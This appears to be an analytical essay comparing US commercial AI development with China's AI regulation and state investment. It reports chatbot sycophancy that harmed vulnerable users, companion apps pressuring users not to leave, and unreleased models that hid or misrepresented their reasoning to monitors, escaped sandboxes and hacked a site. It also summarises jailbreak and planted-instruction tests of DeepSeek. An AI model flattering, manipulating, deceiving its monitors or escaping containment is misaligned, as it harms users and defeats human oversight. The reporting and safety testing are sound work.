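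In 2025 the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated what generative AI is worth to Americans. They asked users how much they would have to be paid to give it up for a month, and the average answer was $98. With about 82 million regular users, that came to roughly $97 billion a year. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google together earned about $7 billion from it in the United States in 2024, so on these figures the companies kept only a small part of the value they created. But the method counts whatever users like as a benefit, so it would assign a high value to a chatbot that pleased people while misleading them.

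Some of the gains go to people who never use the products. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. Economists would call a published proof a public good, because anyone can use it without leaving less for others. Profit-seeking companies paid for these proofs anyway, presumably because a famous result advertises the model.

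### Chatbots that flatter

Companies train chatbots partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the model to produce more of what scores well. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. In April 2025 OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that this and other changes probably weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery).

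OpenAI tried several versions of the update on a small share of users. Users preferred the answers from one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back the next day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off. Managers released it anyway, users immediately complained about its absurd praise, and the company withdrew it within days.

The company and the journalists agree on all this but differ on how much warning managers had. OpenAI writes that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had opened a chat channel to discuss it. OpenAI also had no formal test for sycophancy at the time, whereas Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Both companies needed revenue, so commercial pressure can't be the whole explanation.

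The withdrawal did not solve the problem, because OpenAI went back to a March version that also flattered people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. One was Adam Raine, a California teenager who had talked to ChatGPT about suicide. It sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family.

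Such cases can't show how often a chatbot causes a crisis, since some of the hundreds of millions of users would have fallen ill anyway. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 percent of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Without a comparable figure for similar people who don't use chatbots, nobody can say how many of those cases ChatGPT caused.

Experiments give better evidence of cause, though for much milder effects. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models sided with the writer in 51 percent of the posts, all of which were chosen because the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a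 flattering chatbot or a non-flattering one. People who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about 25 percent more in the right and were about 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. They also rated its answers about 9 percent higher in quality and were more willing to use it again.

If people prefer flattery, any developer that trains on their approval will tend to produce it, whether or not it has shareholders. A ministry that judged its chatbot by satisfaction surveys would have the same problem, and so might Chinese officials who must meet a target for high rates of AI use. The 11 models included Chinese ones from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, but these also come from private companies, so they aren't evidence of what a state developer would do.

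The need for growth seems to make flattery harder to correct. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which flattered less. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the child-safety group Common Sense Media, found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. A public agency without competitors would have had less reason for alarm, although the episode doesn't prove that OpenAI made the model less safe again.

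### Companion apps and children

Profit explains more of what companion apps do. These apps offer artificial characters to befriend or flirt with, and they earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so a user who stays longer is worth more. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) reports how six of them replied when a user said goodbye. In five of the apps, more than a third of the replies used tactics to keep the user there, such as inducing guilt or hinting at something the user would miss. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, used no such tactics.

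Flattery at least gives users something they enjoy, but nobody asks an app to make leaving difficult. A public health service that offered company to lonely people would gain little from holding on to someone who wanted to go, unless its managers judged it by hours of use. Flourish suggests that companies can resist the temptation as well. And state direction of a country's AI industry doesn't remove it: Talkie, one of the five manipulative apps, belongs to the private Chinese company MiniMax. (China has since written rules for companion chatbots, which the next section covers.)

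The most serious accusations concern children. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose app lets people chat with invented characters, over the death of her 14-year-old son. Other families accused the company of manipulating and isolating children and exposing them to sexual content. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida did so in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states accuse the company of promising parents safety that it did not deliver and of using children's data without proper consent. The states also describe ChatGPT's flattery and imitation of emotion as ways to make users dependent. All of these remain allegations.

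### The race to release

The attorneys general also accuse OpenAI of rushing from one release to the next without enough testing. Some AI company employees have similar fears about unreleased models. In November 2026 Mills reported, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. The models had proved difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and some hid their reasoning or misrepresented it to their human monitors. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

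These sources are anonymous, and they fear a decision that executives haven't made yet. So far both companies have held the models back. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. Anthropic added that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and unreleased models were indeed responsible for a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

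Companies can rush even if everyone in them would prefer to wait. Suppose two laboratories share a market worth 10, and each can test its new model for another three months or release it now. If only one releases now, it takes 8 and leaves 2 for its rival. Each early release causes expected harm of 6, of which the laboratory bears 1 and the public 5.

| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 5, B gets 5; the public loses nothing | A gets 2, B gets 7; the public loses 5 |
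| A releases | A gets 7, B gets 2; the public loses 5 | A gets 4, B gets 4; the public loses 10 |

A gets 2 more by releasing, whatever B does, and the same holds for B. So both release and get 4 each, although each would have got 5 if both had waited. The example leaves out what customers gain from having a better model sooner, which could be a lot. In July 2026, senior employees of several laboratories described much the same problem in a statement on the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

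The release race is a better argument for state direction than flattery is, because a state that controlled both laboratories could order them to wait. But a law requiring the tests would have the same effect, and so would full liability. If each laboratory had to pay for the full harm of 6, releasing alone would bring it 2 instead of 7, and waiting would be more profitable whatever its rival did.

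State control also works only as far as the state's authority reaches. Two governments that each feared the other's AI would face the same choice as the two laboratories, with nobody above them to impose a rule. Within China, Wuhan's early approval of driverless taxis suggests that cities competing for companies can rush too.

### The lawsuit over a joint slowdown

Laboratories could also escape the trap by agreeing to wait. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the whole industry to cooperate on a slower pace. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

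Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies under antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain competition. Huamani reports their argument that an agreement to improve products more slowly reduces what subscribers get for their money. They don't object to a company slowing down alone, but a company that does so is at a disadvantage against its competitors. They would also accept companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

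The subscribers have a useful precedent for their lawsuit. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to unsafe structures, and the Court replied that only Congress could make such an exception to antitrust law. The subscribers still have to prove that the AI companies made an agreement, and executives' public praise for an essay may not amount to one.

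Even a weak suit could discourage companies from discussing restraint. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering safety conversations. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, ruled out an exemption because the companies could use it to collude. His worry is reasonable, since executives allowed to meet about testing could also discuss prices or ways to shut out smaller rivals. Only the profit-driven model creates this conflict between safety and competition law, because a state that owned the laboratories wouldn't need them to agree with one another.

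### Lobbying and the "race with China"

AI companies also spend money to shape the rules that might restrain them. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its federal lobbying spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, the most of any large technology company. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) notes that the industry increased its spending that quarter as it faced the prospect of more regulation.

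Election spending is far larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave before the 2026 midterm elections. The money went to super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections, and to groups that don't disclose their donors. Not all of it was given to oppose regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

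Companies that oppose AI rules have often argued that the rules would help China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the argument to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill requiring developers to test powerful models for safety before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". A group funded by Meta ran advertisements on the same theme in 2025 and argued against separate state laws. OpenAI also cited competition with China when it argued for looser copyright limits on training data.

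The people who make this argument may believe it, but it describes China's plans poorly. Transformer notes that the AI Plus plan, which focuses on spreading AI through the economy, never mentions superintelligence or artificial general intelligence, the human-level AI that American laboratories say they are racing towards. The article's author discloses that Transformer's main funder has close links with Anthropic. Both Anthropic and Nvidia have used the rivalry with China to serve their business interests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cites the danger from China in calling for tighter controls on chip exports, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America will win by sharing its technology.

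It is harder to tell how much the lobbying achieved. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, but his stated reason was that it singled out the largest models whether or not their use was risky. A year later he signed a milder law that makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Kulacki (2025), in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, argues that President Trump won the industry's money and support by promising it free rein. That fits the administration's record in 2025, but it doesn't easily explain September 2026, when several industry leaders were calling for safety measures and Trump rejected regulation, saying it could bankrupt them.

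A state developer would need lobbyists less because it would already be part of the government. This might make it harder to regulate, because officials would be writing rules to restrain their own colleagues. Private companies under state direction also lobby, as Baidu did in Beijing in 2023.

### Whether corporate form restrains profit

OpenAI has tried harder than most companies to put a mission above profit in its legal structure. It began in 2015 as a non-profit organisation that aimed to make advanced AI benefit humanity. When it later created a company to attract investors, the non-profit's board kept control of it. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, investors pressed for a reversal, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal power to remove him, but the company depended on employees and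 investors who wanted him to stay.

In October 2025 OpenAI's for-profit company became a public benefit corporation, which gave investors more ordinary terms. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft. It kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model. On safety and security questions, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. OpenAI accepted these terms after negotiating with the attorneys general of Delaware and California.

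Formally, this is stricter than Delaware's usual balancing rule for public benefit corporations. But at the time of the conversion the foundation and the company had almost the same board members, and much of the foundation's wealth now depends on the company's share price. The committee's power to stop a release does little to constrain everyday product targets. Turley declared the Code Orange in the same month as the conversion.

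AI laboratories have sometimes put caution ahead of revenue. Time magazine reported in 2024 that Anthropic had finished its first Claude model in the summer of 2022 but held it back because it feared starting an AI race. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT that November started such a race. In September 2026, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for the second time, after its AI agents had again escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for running them safely.

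It's hard to credit the corporate form with these decisions. The directors of an ordinary Delaware company could have defended each one as good for the company's long-term value, since escaped agents would harm its business too. Anthropic's founders had also left OpenAI partly over safety and might well have been cautious under any charter.

### Courts, the press, staff and competition

Courts have been slow to decide whether chatbot companies are liable for harm. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of Garcia's claims against Character.AI to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects such as missing age checks, and declined at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech. This exposed chatbot makers to product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products. But Garcia and several other families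 then settled, so no court decided whether the app had caused the death. According to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a summary of court records published by an app maker, no court had found a chatbot company liable for any death or injury by October 25, 2026.

Lawsuits can still seriously damage a company. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection on October 12, 2026, and its chief executive partly blamed legal and regulatory trouble, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The company says in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it will shut the platform down if it can't find a suitable buyer. Other companies now have a strong reason to check users' ages, though bankruptcy may leave later victims with little to collect. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026)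 reports that OpenAI, a much larger company, faces 33 coordinated suits in San Francisco.

Public criticism works faster when a fault is easy to see. OpenAI withdrew the HH version within days of users mocking it for finding potential in a "soggy cereal cafe". The March version's flattery was less ridiculous, and it remained the default until August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries did not publish their investigation until November.

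Employees often notice problems early. Around 2020, Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, found that the company's model sometimes gave disturbing, detailed answers to questions about eating disorders and suicide. Krueger and others thought it risky to let the companion app Replika use the technology. OpenAI and Replika stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its models for adult content. In October 2025, when its growth was under pressure, OpenAI announced that adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Krueger said the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

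Competition protects programmers and other customers who can judge what they are buying. But it discourages companies from fixing flattery, because users like being flattered and may leave when it stops. Turley's Code Orange message described "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" at a time when the safer product was losing its appeal.

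## What China's strict AI regulation requires and what it has achieved

China has rules against several harms that lawsuits and competition have been slow to correct in the United States. Since July 2026, companion chatbots in China may not flatter users into emotional dependence or keep talking to stop them leaving. The same rules forbid chatbots to generate content that harms the nation's honour. Chinese AI regulations protect both users and the party-state, often in the same legal article. The authorities publish many figures on what they have removed, but very little on whether people are safer.

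### Five sets of rules

China regulates AI mostly through separate sets of rules, each for one kind of product. A company must obey every set that covers its product, so a companion app can be subject to all five.

| Rules | In force since | Main duties | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Promote approved values, offer an off switch, file the algorithm | Cyberspace Administration, with industry, police and market regulators | Warnings, suspended updates, fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |
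| Synthetic media | January 2023 | Label misleading fakes, register users' real names, file the algorithm | Cyberspace Administration, with industry regulators and police | Those in other laws |
| Generative AI | August 2023 | Assess security, file, use lawful data, block banned content | Seven government bodies | Those in other laws; otherwise warnings, correction orders, suspension of the service |
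| Labelling of AI content | September 2025 | Add visible labels and hidden marks | Online platforms, app stores and regulators | Removal or limited reach for content; those in other laws |
| Human-like companions | July 2026 | Prevent dependence, intervene in crises, protect minors | Provincial cyberspace offices and app stores | Warnings, closure of the service, fines up to 200,000 yuan |

*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) traces the recommendation rules to a dispute over who sets the news agenda, which began with a Party backlash in 2017 against ByteDance, whose news apps let algorithms choose what each reader saw. The rules require companies to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and to display suitable content on front pages and in lists of popular searches (DigiChina, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, 2022).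 Companies may not manipulate those lists to influence public opinion themselves.

The draft came to cover other concerns as it moved through the bureaucracy, including the treatment of delivery workers. Users gained the right to switch off personalised recommendations and delete the tags that companies attach to them. Companies may not charge customers unreasonably different prices based on their habits, or design algorithms that lead people into addiction or overspending. The final version added protection against fraud for elderly people but dropped a ban on discriminatory user tags.

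The synthetic-media rules, which regulators finished five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, cover software that generates or alters text, images, voices and video. Providers must label anything that might mislead the public, prompt users to get consent from anyone whose personal information they edit, and register users under their real names. Real-name registration helps the police find the maker of a satirical video about a leader just as much as it helps them find a fraudster who has cloned someone's voice.

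The generative AI rules followed in August 2023. The April draft had required training data and answers to be "true and accurate", but the final text, in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), requires effective measures to improve accuracy. It applies only to services for the public, so a company can experiment internally without filing. Providers may not collect unnecessary personal information, and they must try to prevent children from relying too heavily on the services. When they discover illegal content, they must remove it, adjust the model and report it to the authorities.

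China's 2025 labelling rules require AI-generated content to carry a notice that people can see or hear and a hidden mark in the file's data. Platforms must look for these marks and warn viewers about content that seems to be AI-generated. They may limit the reach of unlabelled content, take it down or restrict the account that posted it, according to the Chinese news report *原创内容被判“AI生成未标识” 用户把平台告了* (上游新闻, 2026).

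The fines in China's AI rules are small. The maximum for a companion service that endangers someone's life or health is about $30,000, which is little to a large company. Other laws allow much larger fines. The Personal Information Protection Law permits up to 5 percent of a company's annual turnover, and in 2022 regulators fined Didi about $1.2 billion under that law and two other data laws. But the greatest threat to a company that depends on Chinese users is an order to remove its product.

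### What the companion rules cover

Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm's summary of the newest rules, lists bans on emotional manipulation and "excessively catering to users". The service must stop promptly when a user asks to leave. It must remind users who show signs of dependence that they are interacting with an AI, and notify them after every two hours of continuous use.

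Minors may not have virtual partners or virtual family members. Children under 14 need a parent's consent for other companion services, and parents can block particular characters and limit spending. If a user of any age appears to be considering suicide, the provider must intervene and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact. The provider must therefore collect that contact's details and monitor conversations for signs of distress, so users lose some privacy.

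These rules leave large gaps. They exclude services for answering factual questions, for work and for education, so it isn't clear that they would cover a general assistant such as ChatGPT, which Adam Raine used. They also apply only to services offered to the public inside China. MiniMax markets Talkie, one of the apps that manipulated users who said goodbye, in other countries, where users probably gain nothing from Beijing's ban on the practice.

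California adopted a narrower law on companion chatbots in 2025. It requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know are minors at least every three hours to take a break. It also lets injured users sue. As written, China's rules give users more protection, particularly children.

### One chatbot from training to launch

Suppose a company in Hangzhou has trained its own general chatbot and wants to offer it to the public. It must first be able to show that its training data came from lawful sources. It then hires annotators, who write and rank sample answers used to train the model.

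A 2024 draft national standard, translated into English in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), sets safety rules for data annotation. At least 30 percent of the annotation used for fine-tuning, the later training that shapes the model's answers, should concern safety. In one example, a user asks how to run a red light safely. The good answer explains why nobody should, and the bad one recommends avoiding the cameras. If more than 5 percent of the safety entries break the rules, the company must discard the whole batch. China issued the final standard in April 2025, and it may differ from the draft.

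Next the company assesses its own model. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), a technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, set detailed thresholds for this assessment, and a national standard succeeded it in 2025. The 2024 document required the model to refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it should not answer and no more than 5 percent of a sample it should answer. The second sample had to include questions about China's political system and history, so a company could not pass simply by making its chatbot refuse to discuss China.

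The company submits its documents to the local cyberspace office, which passes the application to the national regulator. The 2022 recommendation rules require officials to accept complete documents within 30 working days, but for chatbots, filing works more like applying for a licence. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials were putting questions to companies' models, often on political subjects. An employee of one Hangzhou company told the newspaper that its model had failed at first for unclear reasons and needed months of adjustment to pass.

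Once the regulator accepts the filing, the company can launch. It must display the model's name and filing number, label its output, handle complaints, and explain its training data and algorithms to inspectors on request. Another company that builds an app on this chatbot's model only has to register with the local office.

Many companies have completed the process. 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice from the national regulator, counts 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps by the end of October 2026. That is up from 988 and 598 at the end of June, according to 第一财经's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The regulator gives no number for rejected applications, so the totals don't show how demanding the test is, but they suggest that the test hasn't prevented a large market from developing.

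### Political control as a safety requirement

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from attack). The draft annotation standard uses it for a list of risks that begins with content that violates "socialist core values", including incitement to overthrow the socialist system and anything that harms the state's image. The list also covers discrimination, stolen trade secrets, invasions of privacy and damage to people's health, such as from bad medical advice.

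CSET's introduction to the translation says the standard treats censoring criticism of Communist Party rule as part of safety. The standard doesn't explicitly mention such criticism, but "harms the image of the state" is broad enough to include it, and a company that needs official approval for its product has good reason to read the phrase broadly.

Article 4 of the Interim Measures combines a ban on content that undermines the socialist system with a duty to prevent discrimination and protections for privacy and reputation. A government could adopt the duty to prevent discrimination without the content ban, and Sheehan argues that democracies can borrow tools such as the algorithm registry for their own purposes. Chinese users can't choose between the ban and the duty, however, because the same regulator enforces both.

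The standard's list also has no entry for help with biological weapons or for models that deceive or escape from their operators, both major concerns for American laboratories. Its clause on other illegal content could still cover some weapons advice. A Chinese government framework published in September 2025 discusses both risks, but companies don't have to follow it.

### What researchers have measured about censorship

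Political censorship is the best-measured effect associated with China's AI rules. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and foreign models 145 political questions in *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026). DeepSeek refused 36 percent of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent, while models from OpenAI and Meta refused less than 3 percent. When the Chinese models answered, their replies tended to be shorter and less accurate.

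Censored training data could explain part of this, since Chinese websites had removed much political material before any chatbot learned from them. Pan and Xu therefore asked their questions in both Chinese and English. The language of the question affected the answers less than the model's country of origin did, which suggests that developers also restricted the answers on purpose. Such restrictions would help a model pass the filing tests, but the study can't separate the effect of the AI rules from that of China's older censorship laws.

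Censorship may also affect answers that have nothing to do with politics. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that 19 percent of the programs written by DeepSeek's R1 model ordinarily had serious security flaws. The figure rose to 27 percent when the request mentioned that the software was for an industrial system in Tibet. The company thought this was probably an unintended effect of political training. CrowdStrike sells protection against such flaws, and other researchers should repeat the test, but the result suggests that a rule meant to protect the state can make products worse for ordinary users.

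### Enforcement campaigns

Chinese regulators do enforce these rules. In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration began a national campaign against misuse of AI. *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), an official announcement on Xinhua's website, reports that the first phase dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products, including some that had never completed their filing or lacked proper labels. Officials and platforms also removed over 6 million items. Huawei added a check of filings and labels to its app store, and DeepSeek began screening its training data for malicious samples.

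The second phase concentrated on fakes, impersonation and harm to children. 新华网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) counts another 5.6 million items and 49,000 accounts by early September. Platforms had removed invented disaster scenes, face-swapped celebrities and violent cartoons aimed at children. They had also punished accounts for using AI to rework classic novels such as *Journey to the West* in ways that radically changed the main characters' images. Most people would call the fake disasters harmful, but a vulgar parody of a novel does no obvious harm. The announcement doesn't break down the 5.6 million items by type, so the total can't be treated as a count of harms prevented.

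Removals are also a poor measure of harm because they depend on how well platforms detect fakes as well as how many people post. If platforms remove 1 million fake videos one year and 2 million the next, they may have become twice as good at finding them, or people may have posted twice as many. To know which, researchers would need to check a random sample of videos before and after the campaign, or count how many people lost money to fakes. The campaign announcements contain no figures of this kind.

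Labelling rules might not stop people from being misled, even if everyone complied fully. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues tested labels on about 1,600 Americans in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). Most participants believed the label, but it didn't make the policy arguments they read less convincing. A label may work better on a fake photograph of a flood, because the viewer mainly needs to know whether the flood happened.

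Labelling has also caused mistakes. A platform decided that a user named Tang had posted AI-written text without a label, hid the post and suspended Tang's posting rights for a day. The company refused to explain how its detector worked, calling it a trade secret. The Beijing Internet Court (北京互联网法院) ordered the company to restore the post and delete the violation from its records, as the court describes in *案例丨平台认定用户发布内容为AI生成应当承担解释说明义务* (2026). According to 费's *平台删除未标识AI生成文章称“技术秘密无需向作者解释” 法院判决：需解释、恢复文章* (2026), the court received 6,909 cases about platform penalties of all kinds in the first ten months of 2026, up from 311 in 2024.

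The companion rules changed products before taking effect. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*, reports that ByteDance and Alibaba withdrew features that let people create their own characters. Tencent had removed a similar feature in June. Users lost tutors and work assistants as well as companions, and some protested at losing their conversations. The rules exempt education and office work, so the companies seem to have found it easier to remove the whole feature than to separate permitted characters from forbidden ones.

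Nobody yet knows whether this has made children less lonely or less dependent. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors, in which over a fifth said they wanted to talk only to AI. Repeating the survey would help, but a better test would compare children who lost access to companion apps with similar children who had never used them. No published study appears to have measured the effect of any of the five sets of rules on self-harm, fraud or addiction.

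### Safety tests of Chinese and American models

Tests of the models themselves provide some independent evidence, most of it unfavourable to China. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared DeepSeek's models with several from OpenAI and Anthropic. When testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The center also planted malicious instructions in material read by AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on the American models.

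The center is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI abroad and had an interest in this result. But private testers also found weaknesses. In January 2025, researchers at the American networking company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania attacked DeepSeek's R1 with 50 harmful prompts and succeeded every time. The same attack succeeded 26 percent of the time against OpenAI's o1-preview and 96 percent against Meta's largest Llama model.

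Meta's result makes it hard to attribute the difference to nationality or regulation. Llama and R1 are both open-weight models, so testers can run them without the filters that companies add to their own chatbots. Chinese rules apply to the service the public uses, including those filters. A downloaded DeepSeek model may therefore comply with harmful requests even if the company's own app in China blocks them. This is a limit of the regulation as well as of the tests, because criminals can download the model too.

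The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI safety, graded AI companies' safety practices in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba received a D and a D−. Two American companies, xAI and Meta, also received a D, so the gap among American companies was about as large as the gap between the best of them and the Chinese companies.

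All these tests cover models from 2025 or earlier, and both countries' models have changed a lot since then. The tests show that passing China's filing process doesn't make a model resistant to misuse, but they can't show what DeepSeek's models would have been like without Chinese regulation. American companies, which faced no comparable legal requirement, did better on several tests, perhaps because they had more money for safety work or more business customers who demanded it.

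### Whether the rules bind anyone

Sheehan argued in 2023 that China's AI regulations matter to the companies that have to build products under them. He was answering foreigners who dismissed the rules as meaningless, mainly because Xi and the Communist Party have unchecked power to disregard them. Each new regulation gives officials more expertise and reuses tools such as the algorithm registry, which makes the next one easier to write and enforce.

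Events since then mostly support Sheehan. Three of China's largest technology companies gave up popular features because of the companion rules, and more than a thousand services have gone through filing. The Beijing Internet Court made a platform justify its decision to one user. These effects show that companies could not safely ignore the rules.

The objection still holds for the state. In Tang's case a court restrained a company, so we can infer little from it about what would happen if a user challenged an order from the Cyberspace Administration to delete a true but embarrassing story. The Interim Measures place nearly all their obligations on providers, although officials must keep confidential any secrets and personal information they learn during inspections. Officials can also relax enforcement when they want companies to grow faster, as the softening of the 2023 draft showed.

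The rules give Chinese users some real protection against companies but very little against the government. This is evidence that a state can make companies change their behaviour, which is a premise of the argument that state direction serves the public. It doesn't show whether the public would choose those changes.

### The European alternative

The EU's AI Act shows that a government can provide much of this protection without political control of content. It bans some practices, including using AI to manipulate people in ways likely to cause significant harm and, except for medical or safety reasons, to infer employees' emotions at work. Systems used for decisions such as hiring or lending face stricter requirements on data quality and human oversight. Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

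European companies don't have to promote official values or submit a chatbot's political answers to a regulator before launch. EU fines are far larger than those in China's AI rules, at up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for a banned practice. China can act faster. It began enforcing the companion rules only three months after publishing them, while the EU is introducing its Act over several years. The European Commission gained the power to fine makers of general-purpose models only in August 2026, so we can't yet tell whether the European approach has reduced harm either.

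## What Chinese state investment and planning have produced

China's rules show that officials can make companies stop doing something, but getting companies to build something useful is a harder test of state direction. By 2023, government venture capital funds had put $184 billion into Chinese AI firms, and local governments have since promoted hundreds of AI data centres. China now has cheap models that people around the world use, but it is much less clear that the public money produced them. Much of the new computing capacity sits idle.

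### Where the venture capital went

Tracing the state's investments is difficult because most of the money passes through other funds first. A city might invest in a provincial fund, which invests in a privately managed fund, which buys shares in a robot maker. Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, matched the names in two commercial databases of funds and deals to China's company register, which records each firm's shareholders. By following the shareholdings through as many as four layers, they linked more than 90 percent of the money to firms that make a product or sell a service.

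They counted 1,863 government funds, which invested $912 billion in the decade to mid-2023. In a typical year that was about as much as the United States spent on all its industrial policies. About 23 percent of the money went to AI, with 9,623 firms receiving $184 billion. (That is only 20 percent of $912 billion, probably because the economists could not trace all the money to a firm.)

The study defines AI firms loosely, as any company whose registered description contains a term such as "big data", "automation" or "machine learning". About 1.4 million Chinese companies meet this definition. Fewer than 1 percent of them received government venture capital, and some that did may have little to do with AI.

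Government funds have reached places that private investors avoid. Private funds cluster in the rich coastal provinces, and some poorer provinces have almost none. Government funds are spread across the country much as AI firms are, and poorer provinces have slightly more than their share. This matters because China restricts where people can settle, so a founder in a poor province can't always move to Shanghai to look for investors.

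The firms that government funds chose looked less promising at the start than those chosen by private funds, which had on average produced about three times as much software before the investment. But the government-backed firms' software output then grew faster, rising by around 500 percent by the end of 2023. We would expect worse results if officials had simply been giving money to friends and failing companies.

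But fast growth from a low base doesn't show that the state invests better. Suppose a government-funded firm goes from 2 software products to 12, while a privately funded firm goes from 6 to 18. The government-funded firm has grown by 500 percent and the other by only 200 percent, but the privately funded firm has added 12 products and the government-funded firm 10. In the study, firms with private money still produced more software in total.

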